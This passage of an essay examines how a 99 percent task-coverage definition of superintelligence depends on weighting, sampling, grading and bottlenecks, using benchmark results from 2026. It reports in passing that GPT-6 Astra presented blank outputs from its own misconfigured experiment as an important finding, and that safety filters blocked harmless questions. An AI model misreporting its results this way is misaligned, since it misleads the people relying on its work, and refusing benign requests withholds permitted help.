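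These models are old now, but their scores still show how much the total depends on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20 percent each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40 percent, GPT-5 would score 74 instead of 57. Someone interested in office work might well prefer those weights.

The score also depends on how abilities are split. Three of the ten abilities are kinds of memory, so memory makes up 30 percent of the score. If psychologists treated memory as one ability, the test would have eight abilities weighted at 12.5 percent each, and GPT-5 would score about 65. The test's model of cognition distinguishes these kinds of memory on the basis of more than a century of research. But evidence that abilities are distinct in people does not show that they matter equally, and the equal weights are the paper's own choice.

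This list is also a poor basis for defining superintelligence. A full score means only that an AI matches a well-educated adult. The test also leaves out specialised professional knowledge, so an AI that could design a new drug would get no credit for that ability.

### All computable tasks

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided choosing a list by including every task that a computer could set. Their 2007 measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, is

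Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in a set *E*. The symbols have the following meanings:

- *π* is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game of chess against a particular opponent is one example.
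- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's value in the environment, meaning the total reward it can expect there. It lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

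The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, and it halves with each extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. An agent that earned 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second would add about 0.00088 and 0.0000002 to its score. There are infinitely many environments, but their weights sum to at most 1 because the programs are written in a code in which no complete program is the beginning of another.

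Unlike coverage, the measure doesn't compare agents with humans, and it gives credit for partial success. But it solves the splitting problem, because every part of every task is already in *E* with a weight that depends on its own shortest program, so nobody can raise an agent's score by rewriting the list.

However, nobody can calculate the score either. To find an environment's complexity, someone would have to find a program that describes it and rule out every shorter one. Some of those shorter programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. A program that has run for a very long time might still turn out to describe the environment, or it might run forever. The length of any program known to describe the environment is an upper limit on its complexity, but in general researchers can't prove that no shorter one exists. They would also have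 to add up infinitely many values, some of which depend on rewards that arrive arbitrarily late.

The weights also depend on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. The rules of chess might take several thousand bits in an ordinary language but only five in one with a built-in command for chess, which would make chess one of the heaviest tasks in the set.

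Two agents could swap places in the ranking if the reference machine changed, because the weight contains the complexity as an exponent. A difference of 100 bits in complexity can multiply or divide a weight by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Mathematicians often regard the choice of machine as unimportant because complexities on two machines differ by at most a constant, the length of the longer of the two interpreters needed to translate programs between them. That constant is a tiny part of the total length for very complex environments, but it can still change their weights by a large factor. *From AGI to ASI*, which Legg and Hutter co-authored, accepts that the choice may matter in practice.

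The paper also discusses the objection that average performance across all computable worlds has little to do with usefulness in this one. Most of the simplest environments are small puzzles that nobody would care about. One response is to restrict the set to tasks of "current and future human interest", or to give such tasks more weight. Restricting the set would invalidate many of the mathematical guarantees that make the theory attractive. With either approach, someone has to decide what interests people, a problem Legg and Hutter had avoided. The paper uses the measure only to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, and it describes its own threshold for superintelligence in ordinary language.

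### Projects that take months

Every source except the last has an upper limit on task length. A few GDPval tasks take several weeks, but the average is one working day. Much of the intellectual work that people admire, such as running a research programme or writing a history book, takes months or years.

An AI's coverage depends on how the tasks are weighted. A list might contain 100 tasks of seven hours each and one six-month project, such as writing a book, that takes 1,000 hours. An AI that beats humans on every short task but fails the project has a coverage of 99 percent if all 101 tasks count equally. If tasks are weighted by hours, its coverage is 700 out of 1,700, or 41 percent. Dividing the project into 143 tasks of about seven hours would change what the test measures, because an AI could do each piece well and still produce a bad book if the chapters contradicted each other.

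Weighting tasks by hours gives absurd results for the largest projects. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that a superintelligence would outperform humans on the kind of project that takes 20,000 experts ten years, or about 360 million hours. A single task of this size, added to GDPval, would account for more than 99.99 percent of the total weight.

Long and short tasks can also favour different models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI systems, tested GPT-6 Astra against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rating was about 90 points higher than Sol's on projects that span several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of files, but about 45 points lower on the shorter tasks in the company's adapted version of GDPval. Astra took about half as many steps as Sol on the GDPval tasks, which may explain its lower rating. Progress on short tasks therefore can't be used to measure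 progress on long ones. If long projects are the last thing AI learns to do, a coverage definition that omits them will usually give an earlier date for superintelligence.

### Work that people want from a person

Some tasks have value partly because a human does them. A mourner may want the eulogy to come from someone who knew the dead man, and few chess fans would pay to watch two programs play for the world title. A list of tasks can describe such a task by its result, "write a moving eulogy", or by who performs it, "give a eulogy as an old friend". The choice affects whether an AI can beat humans at the task, because no AI can meet the second description, however capable it is.

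If tasks of the second kind have a total weight of 2 percent, coverage can never exceed 98 percent, so a 99 percent threshold is impossible to meet. Coverage rises if those tasks are removed, or if they are kept but judges see only the result and aren't told who produced it. GDPval uses blind judging, but Patwardhan and colleagues warn that graders may have recognised some models by their style, and that answers from xAI's model Grok occasionally identified it by name.

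*JobBench* instead selects tasks by how much experts in various professions want to delegate them to AI. This leaves out work people would rather keep, so a high score shows that AI can relieve people of unwelcome chores but is weaker evidence that it could replace them.

Blind judging seems the best choice for defining superintelligence, because an audience's preference for human company has no bearing on how capable the machine is. Employment forecasts, however, need to account for that preference. If patients insist on a human therapist, that job will survive no matter how well AI does in a blind comparison.

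### Thinking with the hands

Surgeons, nurses, mechanics and laboratory scientists think while they work with their hands. A surgeon who feels unexpected resistance may change the plan mid-cut, so it is hard to say where the intellectual part of the task ends.

An editor can treat mixed tasks in three ways. Suppose 20 tasks on a list of 100 combine thinking with physical work, and an AI without a body wins all the others. The AI's coverage is 100 percent if the editor drops the mixed tasks and 80 percent if the editor keeps them whole. The editor could instead keep only the thinking, for example by showing the AI a video of an operation and asking what the surgeon should do next. If the AI wins half of these reduced tasks, its coverage is 90 percent. But the reduced tasks may leave out the skill that matters most, since a video does not convey what the surgeon felt by touch.

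*A Definition of AGI* excludes motor skills and the sense of touch because it measures the mind, not the quality of the body attached to it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes manipulation and robotic intelligence among its nine scales of AI capability. If the scales had equal weights, a system without a body would score nothing on those two and could earn at most seven ninths of the total, or 78 percent. Its real limit would be lower, because the OECD also regards a body as part of full human social interaction.

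Intellectual tasks may become harder to separate from physical ones as language models learn to operate machines. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis released a test in which models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises, keeps its notes and code, and is then tested in rooms it has not seen. If a model fails to pick up a cup, the cause may be its planning or the robot's fingers. A definition that includes such tasks has to specify which robot the AI may use, because a better hand would raise the share of tasks on which the AI beats humans without making it more intelligent.

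### Tasks that do not exist yet

O*NET and Upwork can supply only tasks that people already do, but the range of work keeps changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for AI in more kinds of projects and combining tasks in new ways. AI-related projects also had larger budgets.

AI can create new work by removing old obstacles. An Epoch AI author gives the example of the organization's podcast, whose hosts prepare their questions in advance. If Claude became better than the hosts at writing questions, they would focus on asking good follow-up questions during the conversation. Nobody would have listed that as a separate task while preparation was the harder part. The author therefore expects people who equate a job with a few known tasks to predict that it will be automated sooner than it actually is.

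If the list of tasks is fixed, an AI's coverage can reach 99 percent while people spend much of their day on tasks that aren't on it. Updating the list avoids this but can keep AI permanently below the threshold. Suppose that each year new tasks make up a tenth of all work by weight, and that AI does worse than humans on every new task in its first year and better from the second year on. Its coverage would stay at 90 percent indefinitely, even though it kept improving.

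New tasks don't always lower coverage, however. The human experts in GDPval had an average of 14 years' experience, but nobody has experience with a task that appeared last month. An AI that learns quickly might beat the best available human at once, although it would lose to someone with ten years' practice. Whether new tasks raise or lower its score depends on how fast it learns compared with people, which a fixed list of familiar tasks may not measure.

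## How to test a claim of 99 percent

Even with a fixed list of tasks and weights, nobody can test an AI on every possible lease, diagnosis and proof, so testers have to draw a sample. If they draw it at random, and a task with twice the weight is twice as likely to be picked, they can count every result equally and estimate coverage by the share of wins.

### How many tasks to draw

The simplest test allows no losses. An AI with a true coverage of *C* wins all of *n* independent draws with probability *C*ⁿ. To support a claim of "at least 99 percent" with 95 percent confidence, testers need a sample so large that an AI just below the threshold would pass no more than 5 percent of the time:

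0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The test therefore needs 299 tasks, and the AI has to win them all. An AI with a true coverage of 99.5 percent deserves to pass, but it would fail about 78 percent of the time. A larger sample can allow a few losses, which gives an AI above 99 percent a better chance of passing without making the test easier for one below it.

| Tasks drawn | Losses allowed | Chance of passing at 99.5% true coverage | Chance of passing at 99.9% |
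|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 57% | Over 99% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% | Over 99% |

Existing tests of professional work are too small to support a claim of 99 percent. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), the blind comparison in GDPval used 220 tasks. Even an AI that won all of them would have shown only coverage of at least 98.6 percent.

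Refuting a claim of 99 percent takes far fewer tasks than confirming one. An AI that beats humans on 99 percent of tasks would lose three or more of its first 50 only about 1.4 percent of the time, so testers who saw three losses could reasonably stop there.

All these figures depend on the tasks being drawn independently. It would be cheaper to pick ten occupations at random out of a hundred and test 30 tasks from each, but the 300 results would be much weaker evidence. An AI that wins every task in 98 of the occupations and none in the other two has a coverage of 98 percent. It would win all 300 tasks if neither of its weak occupations was picked, which happens 81 percent of the time. With 300 independent draws, it would win them all about once in 430 attempts.

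### Mistakes in grading

A larger sample does not help if the graders make mistakes. Let *f* be the share of wins that they wrongly mark as losses, and *g* the share of losses that they wrongly mark as wins. On average, the coverage they record is

*C*(recorded) = *C* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *C*) × *g*

If *f* is 3 percent, even a perfect AI scores 97 percent. It has about one chance in 9,000 of passing the 299-task test, and drawing more tasks would only make the testers more certain of the wrong figure. Graders can also make the opposite mistake. If they miss half of an AI's failures, an AI with a coverage of 98 percent scores 99 percent.

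Testers could correct for these errors only if they knew the error rates very precisely. If graders record 96 percent and never mark a loss as a win, the true coverage is 98 percent when *f* is 2 percent and 100 percent when *f* is 4 percent.

Graders can be accurate enough when each question has a definite answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested models on questions that are easy for people and used another AI to compare each response with a reference answer. They had a second AI review the responses marked wrong. It judged that about 3 percent of these, or 0.3 percent of all responses, might be right. With a grading error rate of 0.3 percent, a perfect AI would still fail the 299-task test more often than not. The review covered only responses marked wrong, so it did not measure how often the first AI had accepted a wrong answer.

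Reaching that accuracy took a lot of checking. After testing their questions on people, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of the remaining 251 groups of related questions for faults such as ambiguity or a wrong reference answer. Other benchmarks may contain many such faults. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) put questions from nine other benchmarks to people, whose responses matched the official answer only 69.7 percent of the time on average. Some of those people were surely wrong, but the paper argues that there are serious reasons to doubt some of the official answers.

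Most professional work has no reference answer. *An Objective Laboratory Protocol for Evaluating Cognition of Non-Human Systems* (2021) suggests asking a sample of graders to score the same human responses, to find and avoid questions on which their scores vary too widely. Excluding those questions makes the results more consistent, but it also changes the task set. Experts often disagree about legal strategy or the quality of an essay, and if AI is weak at that kind of work, leaving it out raises the AI's coverage.

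### Finding the humans to beat

A definition that compares AI with the best specialist requires testers to find that person for every task. Testing ten candidates once and using the top result would set the standard too high, because the top result is partly luck. If the AI and the ten specialists were all equally good, the AI would come first only one time in 11. It would be fairer to choose the specialist in one round and set the score to beat in a second.

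Tasks in GDPval take seven hours on average. At that rate, ten candidates would need 20,930 hours to complete 299 tasks, and the second round would add 2,093 hours. The total would be about 11 working years from some of the most expensive professionals in the world. Epoch AI estimates that GDPval took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars, even without seeking the best specialist in each field.

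People's scores also depend on the test conditions. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a paper about a set of visual puzzles, warns that studies of human performance on the earlier version differed in their participants, motivation, time limits and interfaces. Kelly and colleagues limited people to pen and paper or a plain notepad, because the models had no tools either. That works for short puzzles, but lawyers tested without a legal database would perform worse than they do at work.

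The AI's set-up can matter even more. Buntz (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning test, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard set-up and almost 100 percent with a custom one. In OpenAI's announcement of the model, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that it beat the human baseline for efficient play on 96 percent of levels. This is effectively a coverage figure, and it would presumably have been lower with the standard set-up.

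Equal time is hard to define when the AI works in minutes, so testers might prefer equal budgets. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 cost over $31 per task on a set of 91 office tasks. If a specialist charges $700 for a day's work, the same money would buy about 22 AI attempts, and testers would have to decide whether the AI could submit the best of them.

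The same report describes how failures become harder to spot as AI improves. Weak models make obvious mistakes, such as missing a file, while stronger ones meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a grader would notice only by combining information from several sources. Graders are therefore likely to overlook a larger share of a strong model's failures, so *g* may rise just as coverage approaches the threshold.

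Mathematics is an exception, because a computer can check the work. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that the proof originally ran to 17.4 million lines of the proof-checking language Lean, and that Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Reading one line a second without sleep, a person would need about 200 days for the first version and 21 hours for the second. Testers have no equivalent of Lean for a merger contract or a treatment plan, so they would need graders at least as skilled as the specialists being tested against the AI. Those graders may be the specialists' rivals or former students.

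### One try or sixteen

The verdict also depends on how often the AI must succeed at a task for it to count. *Humanity's First Exam* measures this directly, using 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues put each question to 18 models six times and calculated each model's success rate under different scoring rules.

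| Rule for success | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of 16 tries, four on each variant | 99.3% | 100% |
| At least one of four tries at a question | 94.2% | 97.9% |
| A single try | 91.2% | 97.8% |
| All four tries at a question | 87.8% | 97.5% |
| All 16 tries, four on each variant | 63.0% | 92.4% |

Opus 5.5 passes a 99 percent threshold under the loosest rule and misses it by 36 points under the strictest. The five best models scored between 96 and 98 percent on a single try but averaged only 86 percent when all 16 tries had to succeed, because even a model that rarely fails is more likely to fail at least once in 16 tries than in one.

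The loosest rule is reasonable for work that is easy to check, such as a computer-checked proof, because the user can discard the failures. The strictest rule suits an AI that books flights or adjusts drug doses without supervision. On average, about half of the models' shortfall under the strictest rule came from questions they got wrong on every try, which repetition would not fix, and the other half came from questions they sometimes got right.

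Testers also have to decide how to score questions a model doesn't answer. Safety filters blocked some of Opus 5.5's responses to harmless questions, and this alone lowered its score under the strictest rule by 4.4 points. Kelly and colleagues counted the blocked responses as failures because a model should not refuse basic, benign questions. A tester measuring only what a model can do might exclude them.

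None of these scores is an estimate of how many simple tasks AI can do. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a panel had failed it, which lowers the models' scores. They also kept a group of questions only if at least three out of four people had solved its original question, which raises the human score. Even so, people got 90.8 percent of those questions right, less than any of the five best models scored on a single try. But nobody asked people to answer 16 times without a mistake, so we can't say whether 86 percent is better or worse than human. If a definition requires the AI to be consistent, testers need to measure human consistency too.

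A strict rule also requires far more testing. To show with 95 percent confidence that an AI succeeds at one task at least 99 percent of the time, testers need 299 successful tries in a row. Doing this for each of 299 tasks would take 89,401 tries. If each try took an hour to grade, one person working full time would need about 45 years to grade them all.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tests models by asking whether it would accept the same work from an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November 2026, Hong found that none of six recent models met this standard on any task.

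*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains the grading method from an earlier round in October. Graders checked each piece of work against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. A score of 65 percent still meant failure, because someone would have had to find and fix the mistakes. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the round had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and a Google account. It got one attempt and no human help.

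One of the October failures shows why a partial score can overstate a model's ability. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these blanks as an important finding about the models' abilities. Its report might have met many of the requirements even though its main conclusion was wrong.

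In November GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent on Epoch AI's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Standard benchmarks show almost no difference between the two. A later issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra matches it. An employer choosing between the models would have learned more from Epoch AI's tasks than from the index. A coverage test would also have missed the gap, because neither model met the full standard on any task.

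A score of zero on so few tasks doesn't rule out substantial coverage. If the November round had 11 tasks, like October's, and they were a random sample of Epoch AI's work, the result would show with 95 percent confidence only that coverage was below 24 percent. But the tasks were not a random sample. Before publishing the October results, Hong and colleagues removed a task in which the AI makes a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try and Epoch AI had partly automated it. Removing tasks that AI has mastered is sensible in a test of what AI still can't do, but it would keep a measure of coverage near zero however much AI improved.

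A score of 100 percent would show only that an AI had matched a competent employee, because the list of requirements can't measure better performance. People graded the work, which was probably wise, because Hong found that the models preferred their own output to better human work.

### What a solved benchmark shows

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 when it came out in September 2026, according to Latent Space. OpenAI rounds this to 98 percent and calls the test saturated, meaning that it can no longer measure improvement. The current version of Tier 4 has 43 problems, according to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, but two are public and do not count towards the main score. A score of 97.6 percent therefore means that Astra solved 40 of the other 41.

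Even for mathematics of this kind, 40 out of 41 doesn't establish 99 percent coverage. If the problems were a random sample of similar ones, the result would support a claim of about 89 percent, and a perfect score would have supported 93 percent. Scores on such small sets can also hide a lot of variation in which problems a model solves. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved six of the 48 problems then in the set on each of two runs, but not the same six. It solved eight in all, so it scored 13 percent on each run, or 17 percent if one success in two tries was enough.

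A developer's access to the problems can be another reason for caution. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had 28 of those 48 problems, with their solutions. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* found no sign that the access had helped. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of those it had never seen, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

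A bigger difficulty is that a FrontierMath score does not compare AI with people. Mathematicians have already solved the Tier 4 problems, so an AI that gets one right has tied with whoever solved it first. If only wins count and answers are judged only on correctness, a perfect Tier 4 score would not raise the share of tasks on which AI beats humans. The AI would have to win on speed or cost, or solve problems that nobody has solved, which Epoch AI collects separately.

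Even if every correct answer counted as a win, Tier 4 might add little to an AI's coverage. If problems like these made up a thousandth of a broad task set, going from solving none of them to solving all of them would raise an AI's coverage by 0.1 percentage points. The AI might not improve on the other tasks. In October, soon after its success on Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra met only 65 percent of the requirements on Epoch AI's office tasks. A small change in a task can also sharply lower a near-perfect score. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra won 98 percent of its runs of the strategy game Slay the Spire at the basic difficulty but only 17 percent at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85 percent.

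### Asking experts instead

Since a proper sample would cost so much, testers might ask a panel of experts to estimate coverage. Economists already do something similar. GovAI's *Predicting AI's Impact on Work* says that ratings of how exposed jobs are to AI usually come from experts who read task descriptions, not from watching AI attempt the tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* rates more than sixty AI research tasks from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates them, and calls the list a first attempt. A panel could rate thousands of tasks in a few weeks, including year-long projects too expensive to run as tests.

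However, experts are unlikely to grade accurately enough to confirm a figure of 99 percent. Suppose a panel judges 95 percent of tasks correctly, whether the AI wins or loses. By the formula for grading errors, the panel would record about 94 percent for an AI with a coverage of 99 percent, and about 90 percent for one with a coverage of 95 percent. The panel could tell that the first AI was better, but it would put both below the threshold.

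Experts may also misjudge which tasks are hard for AI. Kelly and colleagues compared people and models across 19 categories of question and found that models tended to do worse in the categories where people did better (a correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects, one of the easiest categories for people. An expert who assumes that AI can do whatever is easy for people will overlook some of its failures.

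Long experience with a model helps, but it gives a rough answer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged the model "almost" AGI after trying it extensively before its release. He defined AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. One well-informed person can probably judge "most". He also wrote that the model's weaknesses were no longer about simple errors, which made them harder to describe. Two weeks later, Kelly and colleagues reported that the same model answered 93 percent of their simple questions correctly on a single try but got all 16 tries right in only 74 percent of the groups. Someone who tries each task once could easily miss such errors.

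A panel is better than random sampling for refuting a claim of 99 percent, because its members can go straight to the tasks they expect AI to fail at. If they find failures with a combined weight of more than 1 percent, the claim is false. Random sampling would waste most of the testers' effort on tasks that AI wins easily.

Testers could also use a panel of experts to reduce the sample size. If the experts are sure that AI wins tasks making up 90 percent of the total weight, the testers can sample only the other 10 percent. Coverage is then at least 99 percent as long as the AI loses no more than a tenth of the doubtful tasks, and testers could show this with 95 percent confidence from 29 wins in a row instead of 299. But if the AI loses one in fifty of the tasks the experts were sure about, its coverage is at most 98.2 percent, and the 29 tests would never reveal it. To rule that out, the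 testers would have to sample those tasks as well, which would again take hundreds of tests.

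## Whether the remaining tasks matter

Suppose testers confirm that an AI beats the best specialists on 99 percent of tasks by weight. The importance of that result depends on what the other 1 percent contains. If it consists of playing noughts and crosses and giving wedding toasts, the gap makes little difference, and an AI that crosses the threshold deserves to be called superintelligent. If it includes deciding which experiments are worth running, every laboratory project still needs people and can go no faster than they work.

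Weighting tasks by the time or money people spend on them doesn't account for how much other work depends on each one. A hospital pharmacist who spends a minute checking each prescription accounts for a tiny share of the hospital's working hours, but no patient gets a drug until she has checked the prescription.

### How much one slow step costs

Let *f* be the share of a project's time that AI makes instant, while people do the rest at their usual speed. The project then takes 1 − *f* of its original time, so the speed-up is

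*S* = 1 / (1 − *f*)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little to speed up a program if part of it has to run in sequence. If AI removes 90 days of work from a 100-day project, the project takes 10 days, which is 10 times as fast. If AI takes over tasks that used a fraction *f* of the original time and does them *k* times as fast as people, the speed-up for the whole project is 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*).

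| Share of time AI takes over | Days left out of 100 if AI is instant | Speed-up if AI is instant | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast as people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 1,000 | 9.9 |

Both sides of the dispute can cite this table. A speed-up of 100 is enormous, and it is exactly what an AI would need to pass Scott Alexander's test for superintelligence, which requires a century of technological progress in one year. An AI that took over tasks that account for 98 percent of the time could achieve at most half a century. Taking over 99 percent would be enough only if the AI's own part took no time, so in practice it would have to take over more.

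The share has to be measured in time, because counting tasks can be badly misleading. If a 100-day project has 100 steps and the one step that AI can't do takes 40 days, the speed-up is 2.5, although AI does 99 percent of the steps. The measure also has to be elapsed time rather than hours of labour. A biologist may need ten minutes to set up a cell culture, but the project has to wait a week for it to grow. Finally, the share has to be measured over the period before AI took over, because afterwards people work only on the tasks that are left, and a survey of their working day would find no automated work.

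The limit on speed rises if people can skip or replace the slow step. A software team whose human reviews take up 10 percent of the original time can work at most 10 times as fast, however much AI speeds up the rest. If the team reviews only one change in ten, reviews take 1 percent of the original time and the limit rises to 100 times, but more errors go undetected.

Economists describe replacement with a formula that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies to AI research. The two inputs are research labour, *L*, and computing power, *K*. If both start at 1 and labour has weight *a*, the pace of progress is

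*Y* = [*a* · *L*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) · *K*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

The number *ρ* (rho) measures how well more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. When *ρ* is negative, one input can never fully replace the other, but the closer *ρ* is to zero, the more a surplus of one helps. With unlimited AI researchers and no extra computing power, the first term vanishes and the pace rises to (1 − *a*)^(1/*ρ*). If *ρ* is −1, this is the same as the speed-up formula.

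| Weight of the unlimited input | Limit if *ρ* = −1 | Limit if *ρ* = −0.5 | Limit if *ρ* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 | 10 billion |

Forethought gives a limit of about 30 for a *ρ* of −0.2, which matches the figure for equal weights in the top row. Nobody has data from conditions as extreme as those in the bottom row, so its larger figures are not forecasts. But they show that the importance of a missing 1 percent can depend far more on whether anything can substitute for it than on its size.

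### How much one bad step costs

A weak step can also spoil the work around it. The economist Michael Kremer built a model of this in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a simple version, each step has a quality *q* between 0 and 1, and the value of the product is all the qualities multiplied together:

*V* = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

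If an AI does 99 steps perfectly and fails completely at the hundredth, its average quality is 99 percent, but the product is worthless.

In this model, improving the other steps makes the weak step more important. If a product has ten steps, nine of quality 0.9 and one of 0.5, raising the weak step to 0.6 adds about 0.04 to the product's value. If AI first makes the other nine perfect, the same improvement adds 0.1. A person who is good at the one thing AI can't do therefore becomes more valuable as AI gets better at everything else.

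Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb apply the model to automation in *O-Ring Automation*, a 2026 working paper. In their version, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker can spend more time on the others and do them better. They conclude that the usual estimates, which add up the tasks in a job that AI can do, exaggerate how many people AI will replace.

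Their mechanism also complicates a coverage definition, because people can get better at the remaining tasks as AI takes over the others. Suppose someone does all ten steps of a job at a quality of 0.95, for a total value of 0.60, the product of the ten qualities. An AI then takes over nine steps at the same quality, and the person, who can now spend all their time on the last step, does it at 0.99. The total value rises to 0.62. Giving the AI the last step too would lower the value to 0.60, because the AI only matches the person's earlier quality of 0.95 and would now have to beat 0.99. Testers who measured specialists while they were still doing the whole job would therefore have set the standard too low.

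The O-ring model overestimates the harm from a bad step when someone can catch it before it does any damage. An AI that succeeds at a step half the time has a 99.9 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. If a reliable check can identify a successful try, the main drawback of the weak step is the extra computing power it uses.

### Mathematics and AI research in 2026

Mathematicians have such a check in Lean, and mathematics is where AI made its most spectacular advances in 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Claude and Levent Alpöge, which Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, came in November. Earlier in the year AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when a certain kind of algebraic formula can be run in reverse. *From AGI to ASI* lists several other results:

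- refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve a standard type of logic puzzle must grow exponentially with its size (the paper calls them candidates, but OpenAI's came with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* in October 2026)
- a proof that the equations for a fluid under an outside force can break down in finite time
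- a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones
- hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in a single batch

A long proof resembles Kremer's product, since one false step ruins it, but Lean finds the false step and the AI can try again. Proving a theorem also doesn't require waiting for patients, customers or deliveries. The models of 2026 had many weaknesses, such as miscounting objects in pictures, but none of them mattered for proving theorems. This is strong evidence that an uneven AI can far surpass people in a field where it can check its own work.

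The Jacobian counterexample is weaker evidence about the rest of a mathematician's job. The economics writer Noah Smith notes on his blog, Noahpinion, that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, used AI to help him understand it. Smith expects that people will still be needed to understand such results and to tell AI what kind of mathematics they want and why.

AI companies' own research is a harder test, because it combines code, which AI writes well, with planning and long experiments. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end. Some parts of the work were becoming automatic, but people were still involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of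 code changes. In the talk *Research to Reality with Google DeepMind* (2026), Benoit Schillings of Google DeepMind argues that generating code has become comparatively easy, while designing software, understanding large bodies of code and planning remain difficult, which suggests that people were needed for these tasks.

The figure of 88 percent counts changes, not the time people spent on them. If every change used to take the same time, and people still spend that long on 88 percent of them and none on the rest, programming is only 1.14 times as fast. If steering a change instead takes a tenth of the time it took to write one, programming is about 11 times as fast. Google's finding of no overall acceleration makes it unlikely that a gain of that size had reached the research as a whole. But slow training runs or a shortage of chips, rather than the remaining human work, may have held the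 research back.

A month later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more optimistic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. He may have been describing newer work than the October report covered, or a contribution that was important but too small to change the overall trend.

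Outside evaluators did find an acceleration at Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the models' scores on an index of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

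A doubling of pace does not require AI to do nearly everything. Turning the speed-up formula round gives the smallest share of time that AI must have taken over:

*f* = 1 − 1/*S*

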